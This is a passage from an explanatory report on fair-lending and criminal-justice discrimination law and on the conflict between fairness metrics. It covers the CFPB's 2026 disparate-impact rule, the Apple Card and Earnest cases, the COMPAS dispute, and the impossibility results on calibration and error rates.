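The legislative history favours the rule's opponents. According to the Senate report on the 1976 Act, courts and agencies are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", with *Griggs* as a guide, and a House report is similar. The CFPB acknowledges both reports but gives the statute's text priority. Some supporters also objected that the reports came two years after the wording they are supposed to explain, but this objection is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976.

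The bureau also worries that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance their approvals by race, which could raise constitutional problems. Commenters replied that its proposal gave no example of a lender doing so.

None of this settles whether the Act allows impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

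Two lawsuits ask courts to overturn the rule. The advocacy groups National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B (Subpart A)* (2026). Two companies that help lenders comply with discrimination law joined them. The plaintiffs did not seek an injunction to stop the rule while the case is pending, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case on written motions, and briefing runs into January 2027, so an earlier ruling on the merits is unlikely. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to Rouzer's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback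 of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

### What a lender must now show, and to whom

The rule leaves disparate treatment unlawful, including through proxies. A lender still violates the Act if it designs or applies a neutral variable intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The CFPB left the courts to decide what would prove this intent and whether statistics alone could be enough.

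Impact claims are also still possible under other laws. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), describes them. NCLC opposes the rule and represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts suit. The Fair Housing Act still allows impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*. Whether impact claims are allowed over credit cards, car loans and personal loans now depends largely on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

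| Type of credit | Main law | Who may bring a case | What an audit should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Federal agencies, applicants | Different treatment, deliberate proxies, accuracy of reasons for refusal |
| Home loans | Fair Housing Act | Federal agencies, applicants, housing groups | The same, plus disparity, justification and alternatives |
| Cards, car loans, personal loans | State law, where it covers impact | State officials, in some states also applicants | Disparity, justification and alternatives, under the state's own rules of proof |

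An applicant can still bring an impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but would have to persuade a judge that the bureau has misread the Act. Even then, the Act protects lenders who followed a bureau rule in good faith, including a rule that a court later strikes down. A car lender that operates only in states without impact laws therefore has little legal reason to keep testing for disparities, though a national lender still has to. Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race for these tests, but it declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

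New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on December 15, 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). According to the association, a challenger may rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and needn't show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. The association also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If so, an auditor in New Jersey has to look for alternatives before anyone proposes one and document the search. The association argues that lenders can protect themselves only by considering race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these arguments when Romero reported them.

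### Two investigations of lenders

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, for both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no violation of either kind. Investigators read several thousand pages of records, looking for policies that set different standards for women, and interviewed applicants who had complained. They used a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and concluded that their outcomes were similar. Goldman Sachs also had to explain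 its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and in every case it named lawful factors such as credit score, income or missed payments.

Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, sometimes because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. A regression that compares people with equal credit histories will attribute the resulting difference in their credit limits to those records. The result is good evidence against disparate treatment, but using it to rule out disparate impact assumes that credit history is a justified criterion, which the lender would normally have to show at the second step. The department's account omits the overall approval rates for men and women and the list of factors that its analysts held equal, so a reader can't redo the test under other assumptions. The department wrote that credit scoring in its current form needed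 "strengthening and modernization", and that its findings did not disprove unequal access to credit more generally.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office examined how Earnest, a student loan company, had built its model. The investigation ended in a July 2025 settlement, which the office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement itself, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the office's allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation.

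Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the federal figure for each college's average loan default rate. Applicants could lose points because others from their college had failed to repay. According to the state, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest's staff had chosen the variables and weights by hand, assuming they would predict default, without firm procedures for checking whether they did. The company then designed a second model at least partly to replicate the first one's decisions.

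Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before assessing whether they could repay. Underwriters had wide discretion to override the model until 2018, and they discussed their own biases in internal messages. The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required staff to certify that each new criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate.

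The settlement names two banned variables, the Cohort Default Rate and the school's rank. Earnest must test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, keep an inventory of them with their training data and test results, and report to the state annually for three years after an initial compliance report. The state can also request the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published no approval rates, so outsiders cannot calculate an adverse impact ratio or judge how much the college variable mattered. The settlement also did not set a disparity at which a future model would fail.

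Massachusetts based part of its case against Earnest on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it also accused the company of unfair practices under state consumer law. In a similar case today, the state would have to rely more on the consumer law claim.

### Checking the reasons for a refusal

The 2026 rule did not change the duty to explain refusals. A lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B's commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help, but a short, specific list can still misstate why the lender refused.

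Earnest's employees picked the reasons for denying a loan from a drop-down menu. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, various versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used, so an applicant who lost points for her college could not learn this from the denial letter. When the right reason was missing, staff chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, and when it failed to produce one, the application went to an employee who also couldn't see why the scoring model had refused it. An auditor could find the menu's omissions without statistics, by comparing it with the list of model inputs.

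An auditor needs access to the model to check individual letters. For example, the woman who was refused a $12,000 car loan had a score of 640, and the lender's threshold was 680. The auditor changes one fact at a time in her file to a value typical of successful applicants and recalculates her score.

| Change to her file | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances at 20% of their limits, down from 70% | 676 | 36 |
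| Oldest account ten years old, up from four | 660 | 20 |
| No late payment | 652 | 12 |

If the letter cites only the late payment, it is misleading, because the late payment lowered her score the least. She might spend a year paying every bill on time when paying down her cards would help far more. The auditor can repeat this check for a sample of refusals and count how often the stated reasons match the facts that lowered applicants' scores the most.

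There isn't always one right list of reasons for a denial. Regulation B's commentary lets a lender compare an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can rank the reasons differently. In complex models, the effect of one fact may also depend on the others, so the gains from changing each fact separately need not add up to the gain from changing them together. The auditor should therefore use the lender's own method first, then check whether another reasonable method produces very different denial letters.

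The New York State Department of Financial Services noted that lenders have to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. A woman with a low Apple Card limit therefore had no right to an explanation, although Goldman Sachs could produce one when the regulator asked.

### Courts and prisons

A defendant who believes a bail or sentencing tool discriminates by race has a harder case to prove than a mortgage applicant. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect doesn't violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection unless there is a discriminatory purpose.

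Even extensive statistical evidence can fail this test, as it did in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for dozens of other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because the study did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

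By that standard, even a precise measurement of PATTERN's overprediction for Black men would not prove a constitutional violation. Adding race to the score to correct the overprediction could be challenged as disparate treatment. Courts are less strict about sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of sex because it improved accuracy.

Regulations under the Civil Rights Act used to bar state agencies that receive federal money from using practices with discriminatory effects. But individuals have been unable to sue to enforce them since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and the Justice Department repealed its own version in December 2025. A specific statute may be more useful to an auditor. For example, the First Step Act's instruction to reduce "unwarranted disparities" in PATTERN does not mention intent.

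In Canada, a prisoner won a case of this kind without proving intent or bias. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending and his psychopathy. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. A statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 and kept using the tools without doing research to address them.

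Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because the evidence did not show that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Under the statute, this gap helped him because the service was responsible for filling it. An auditor applying the same standard would ask what the agency knew, when it knew it, and what studies it then carried out. The direction of an error is hard to guess without such studies. PATTERN, for example, underpredicts recidivism for Native American men. The remedy in *Ewert* was only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The Court did not order it to stop using the tools.

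### European rules

Direct and indirect discrimination in European law are close counterparts to the American concepts. The EU also regulates the tools themselves. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The same category includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending, unless the Act bans them.

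The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders must assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

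For most credit and law enforcement systems, the developer does the required conformity check itself, and the Act sets no limit on disparities between groups. Older systems are largely exempt until someone changes their design significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A points table that people wrote by hand may not count as an AI system, so these duties might not apply to it even if its scores determine who goes to prison.

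Data protection law already covers some of these tools. A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave her an unfavourable score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau would not owe one if it had made no decision, and the bank did not know how the score worked.

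EU law generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, and usually to human review. An auditor can measure whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If a bank receives 1,000 applications with scores below its threshold and approves only 10, the score effectively determines the outcome, even if an employee signs every refusal.

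In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that cost about €10 a month, the same court held that a company can't meet its duty to inform people by handing over a complex formula. It suggested that the company could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Under that approach, the lender would tell the woman with the car loan that lower card balances would have raised her score from 640 to 676.

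## The COMPAS dispute over calibration and error rates

Discrimination law mostly leaves auditors to choose which statistics to compare between groups, and that choice can determine the audit's conclusion. In 2016, journalists and their critics analyzed the same records from Broward County, Florida, and reached opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS was racially biased.

### ProPublica's analysis

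ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the investigation's method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed by Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS for pretrial release decisions. They then used names and dates of birth to match these people to public criminal records up to April 1, 2016. They found errors in just under 4 percent of a random sample of 400 cases.

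ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new crime within two years, the period in Northpointe's guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

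| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Angwin and colleagues centred their article on these two gaps and said in its subtitle that the software was "biased against blacks".

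ProPublica also compared defendants of the same sex and similar age, criminal record, current charge and later offending. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to have a higher-risk score. Age was the strongest predictor of the score, but the reporters grouped ages into only three bands, so the 45 percent may partly reflect age differences within those bands.

### The replies

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, arguing that a test of bias should compare how often defendants with the same risk label reoffend. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63 percent of Black people and 59 percent of white people reoffended, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different distributions of scores. It also objected that ProPublica had inflated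 the false positives by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores, which gave false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. This gap was smaller in percentage points than the one with medium scores included, but larger as a ratio.

In July 2016 ProPublica defended its use of the false positive rate by taking the defendant's point of view. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting a higher-risk score anyway, which is what this rate measures. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which the positive predictive value measures.

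ProPublica then mixed the two up. It stated in its reply that 45 percent of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, but the 45 percent is a share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants were misclassified. ProPublica made a related mistake in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, where it claimed that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It based the claim on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk score multiplies the odds of reoffending. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But white defendants started from lower odds of reoffending, 0.65 to 1 against 1.06 to 1, so even with a higher-risk score their probability of reoffending was 59 percent, compared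 with 63 percent for Black defendants.

The harshest academic reply came in September 2016 from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the educational and psychological testing standards that federal consultants later used for PATTERN. In a sample of 5,278, the AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Race made no significant difference in a test of differential prediction that also accounted for age and sex, so they concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

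| COMPAS label | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The six-point difference among people with low scores is not trivial. Part of it may exist because the "low" label covers four scores, and Black defendants may have been nearer the top of that range. But the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if COMPAS had overstated Black defendants' risk at a given score.

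Flores and colleagues also recalculated the error rates, with medium and high scores grouped together. They got false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 50 percent, respectively. Their figures confirm the gap ProPublica reported, but they rejected the inference that the gap showed bias.

They were also right that ProPublica had drawn a conclusion from a result that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000. Their objection to the sample itself was weaker. They argued that ProPublica should not have tested the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants, because Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scales before trial, and an auditor has to test a tool as the institution actually uses it. If the scales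 were not designed for that use, the county should explain why it used them that way.

### An error in the shared data

Three years later, the economist Barenstein plotted the dates on which the county had scored each defendant and found a mistake that both sides had missed (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014, could have had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these later defendants if they did not reoffend but kept them if they did, so its file included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded.

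Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also lowers the positive predictive value for all defendants from 61 to 52 percent, so nearly half of the people with higher-risk scores did not reoffend. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates hardly change either, because 62 percent of the 998 had higher-risk scores, compared with 63 percent of the reoffenders who belonged in the file.

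ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from four points to about six, with corrected values of 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants.

By then the file had become perhaps the most widely used data set in research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein found that researchers had generally used it without correcting it. A model trained on it would have predicted too much reoffending, and any comparison of positive predictive values would have contained the same error. One line of code fixes the error, but the corrected file is still a narrow benchmark. It covers two years in one Florida county and records arrests, which are an imperfect proxy for crime. A method that narrows a gap in these data may not do so for another tool.

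### Why the measures conflict

Researchers soon found that the dispute had a mathematical cause. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If the positive predictive value is PPV, then for every correctly flagged person the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV others. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

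FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
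| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool correctly flags more people there. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is the same in both groups, so group A also has more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer people who would not reoffend.

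*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to prove that if a tool has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The result concerns predictive parity (equal positive predictive values) at a single threshold, which is not quite the same as calibration.

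In the invented county with scores from 1 to 5, a score of 4 means a 40 percent risk and a score of 5 means 60 percent, regardless of group. If the county flags 100 people with a 4 and 300 with a 5 in one group, 55 percent of them will reoffend. If it flags 300 with a 4 and 100 with a 5 in another group, 45 percent will. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but predictive parity fails.

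Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect people when a higher score brings a harsher penalty. If Broward County kept everyone with a higher-risk score in jail for 30 days longer than everyone else, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 30 × (0.448 − 0.235) = 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who would not reoffend. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap in error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

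Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 40 percent, 40 percent reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
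- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. It proves that a tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The proof starts from the fact that calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. For example, if 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, the group's scores add up to 500. If the reoffenders have an average score of 0.6, they account for 300, which leaves 200 for the 500 people who do not reoffend, an average of 0.4. If 300 of 1,000 people in group B reoffend, the scores add up to 300.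 Reoffenders with the same average of 0.6 account for 180, which leaves 120 for the other 700 people, an average of about 0.17.

If reoffenders in a group with base rate p have an average score of γ, the average for everyone else in the group is p / (1 − p) × (1 − γ). With the same γ in both groups, these averages match only when the base rates are equal or when γ is 1, meaning that the tool gives every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a 0. Equal base rates make it possible for a tool to meet the conditions but do not guarantee that it will. A tool could meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

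Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies equally to human decision-makers, because it does not depend on where the scores come from. A county that dropped COMPAS and asked judges to estimate the risks would face the same conflict.

### How large the gap has to be

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported these findings to the public. The headline overstates them if readers take it to mean that Broward County could not have narrowed its 21-point gap in false positive rates. The proofs rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but they leave considerable room for narrowing one gap by widening another.

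In the example with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, the false positive rates move closer together as the positive predictive values move apart. The false negative rate stays at 40 percent in both groups.

| PPV, group A | PPV, group B | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40.0% | 17.1% | 22.9 points |
| 65% | 55% | 32.3% | 21.0% | 11.3 points |
| 70.6% | 50.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |

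Allowing a 10-point difference in positive predictive value halves the gap in false positives. The formula doesn't determine whether a real tool can reach these combinations, because that depends on how well the tool predicts in each group. For Broward County, Chouldechova found that allowing even small differences in positive predictive value made a wide range of error rates possible. If the values had to be equal, however, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70 percent of Black reoffenders to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants.

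She also reworked the cut-offs so that COMPAS was wrong equally often about both groups. According to ProPublica, the positive predictive value stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants. A higher-risk label would then have understated Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Broward County would also have had to use different cut-offs by race, which could expose it to a claim of disparate treatment. The county told ProPublica that it had changed nothing in response to the investigation or the research.

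Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a tool meets their three conditions to within a small relative error, either the base rates must be close together or the predictions must be close to perfect. For an error of 1 percent, their bound requires base rates within 10.5 percentage points of each other, or an average score of at least 0.895 for reoffenders. COMPAS is far less accurate than that, and Broward's base rates were 12 points apart, so it could not have met a 1 percent tolerance. At 5 percent, the bound only requires base rates within about 32 points, so it does not rule out any tool in Broward. But it does not prove that a tool could meet a 5 percent tolerance there, which an auditor would have to find out by trying.

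The formula can also help an auditor judge whether differing base rates excuse a particular gap. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, the false positive rate for Black defendants, given their base rate of 51.4 percent, would have been 38 percent. The actual rate was 45 percent, compared with 23 percent for white defendants. On this calculation, base rates account for about 15 of the 21 points between the groups. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, and flagged more Black non-reoffenders along with them.

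Differing base rates are a much weaker excuse for PATTERN, which had a 22-point gap in false positive rates between Black and white men in the 2024 federal review. If PATTERN had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black men as for white men, Black men's false positive rate would have been about 25 percent instead of 41. By this calculation, base rates explain roughly 6 of the 22 points. Keeping Black men's other figures and changing only their base rate to match white men's attributes about 10 points to base rates, which is still less than half. PATTERN also had a lower positive predictive value for Black men. They therefore did worse on both measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute, and the Bureau of Prisons could not defend the tool by pointing to predictive parity.

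### The same conflict in credit scores

Lenders face the same problem whenever default rates differ between groups. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) worked through an example with 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months as having defaulted. They assumed that a lender makes money on borrowers whose chance of default is below 18 percent. By the threshold formula, this means a bad loan costs about 4.6 times (82 / 18) what a good one earns.

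They compared five rules for choosing whom to approve.

| Rule | Who qualifies | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable group thresholds | Each racial group has its own cut-off, where the risk of default is 18% | 100% |
| One threshold | The same cut-off applies to everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of people who would repay, in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same share of people who would repay, and the same share of people who would default, in each group | 80.2% |
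| Demographic parity | The same share of each group as a whole | 69.8% |

In this example, default is the predicted event and refusal is the flag, so a reliable borrower whom the lender refuses is a false positive. Equal opportunity therefore requires equal false positive rates, and equalised odds also requires equal false negative rates.

A single score threshold for all applicants is almost as profitable as the best possible rule, but among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants. To equalise their chances, the lender has to accept a lower score from Black applicants. It then takes on riskier loans in one group than in another and loses about 7 percent of its maximum profit.

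Equalised odds is more expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people, and moving the cut-offs cannot correct for that. The lender has to set two cut-offs for each group, approve everyone above the higher one, and choose at random among the people in between. This lowers accuracy for the groups whose defaults are easier to predict until it is no better than for the hardest group.

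Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the cost falls on the company, because the company can respond by collecting better data, while an applicant whose group the model predicts poorly cannot. But equalised odds also makes the company lend more cautiously, so reliable borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

The profit figures are not a forecast for any lender today. The scores are more than twenty years old, and a score that corresponded to an 18 percent chance of default on any account corresponded to only about a 2 percent chance on a new loan. Setting cut-offs by race would also be disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The example does establish that the profit lost by equalizing error rates would fall if the score predicted default better.

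### What an audit report should contain

Most of the argument over COMPAS was possible only because ProPublica published its data. An audit report can allow a similar check without releasing personal files, by giving the four counts at the top of ProPublica's table for each group and each threshold in use. Anyone can calculate the base rates, both error rates and the positive predictive value from those counts. A report that gives only the positive predictive values, or only the false positive rates, omits results that its critics would want to see.

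The counts need some supporting information:

- The observed frequency of the event at each score, by group, because a broad label such as "low" can conceal differences within it.
- The definition of the event, the follow-up period and the number of people excluded for each reason. A simple count of defendants by scoring date and outcome would have exposed the 998 extra reoffenders.
- Margins of error, especially for small groups.
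- The gap in false positive rates that the base rates alone would produce, so that an agency cannot blame them for all of it.
- The criterion and tolerance that the auditor chose before seeing the results, with the reasons for them. Which measure matters most is a moral question, and the counts cannot answer it.

The report should also list the tool's inputs, because two very different scores can produce identical statistics. Hardt and colleagues proved this with a pair of constructed examples. One score combines a person's financial activity with a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which in this example determines the chance of repayment regardless of race. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. Yet the scores, racial groups and defaults are related in exactly the same way in both examples, so every error rate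 and calibration result is the same. Hardt and colleagues recommend such statistics for "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". An auditor who finds a gap still has to ask which inputs produced it and why the institution uses them.

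## Which statistical measure, if any, is fairness

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates across groups, so an institution that promises fairness has to decide which it means. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether either measure captures fairness at all. To judge their arguments on a single case, suppose a county's bail tool scores 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, the Greens and the Blues, and the county detains everyone with a score of 4 or 5. Suppose also that we know who would be rearrested if released.

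| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 (5% risk) | 200 | 320 |
| Score 2 (10%) | 100 | 240 |
| Score 3 (20%) | 200 | 200 |
| Score 4 (40%) | 300 | 120 |
| Score 5 (60%) | 200 | 120 |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the county uses one threshold. Yet a Green who would have stayed out of trouble is about two and a half times as likely to go to jail as a Blue who would have done the same.

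### Do unequal errors show unfairness?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes between what to believe and how to act. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat in the house, yet still order the injections because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. Calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but Hellman argues that fairness mainly concerns what the judge then does, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

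She argues that any rule for detaining people weighs needless detentions against wrongful releases, and that fairness requires the same weights for every group. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, but only probable guilt for Black defendants, would plainly discriminate. One can describe such a rule by the certainty it requires or by the ratio of errors it accepts, as in the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. So if the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs greatly between two groups, the decision-maker may be weighing errors differently for each group. The county's ratio is 1.9 for Greens and 0.4 for Blues. For COMPAS in Broward County, it was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

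Hellman concedes that the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If a court applied the same standard of proof to people the police had picked at random and to people against whom they had strong evidence, the two groups' ratios would still differ. The county weighs errors identically for Greens and Blues, so an auditor who treated the ratio as proof would wrongly accuse it of weighing them differently.

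Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered discrimination. The auditor should check whether arrest records overstate that group's offending and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Her example is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because victims of abuse reoffend more often. The board's data may be accurate, but the board further harms the prisoner because someone abused him.

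Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that unequal false positive rates measure unfairness at all. One of his arguments has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish that you belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of an unfair procedure on the basis of that difference.
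3. If nobody can complain, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to a group.

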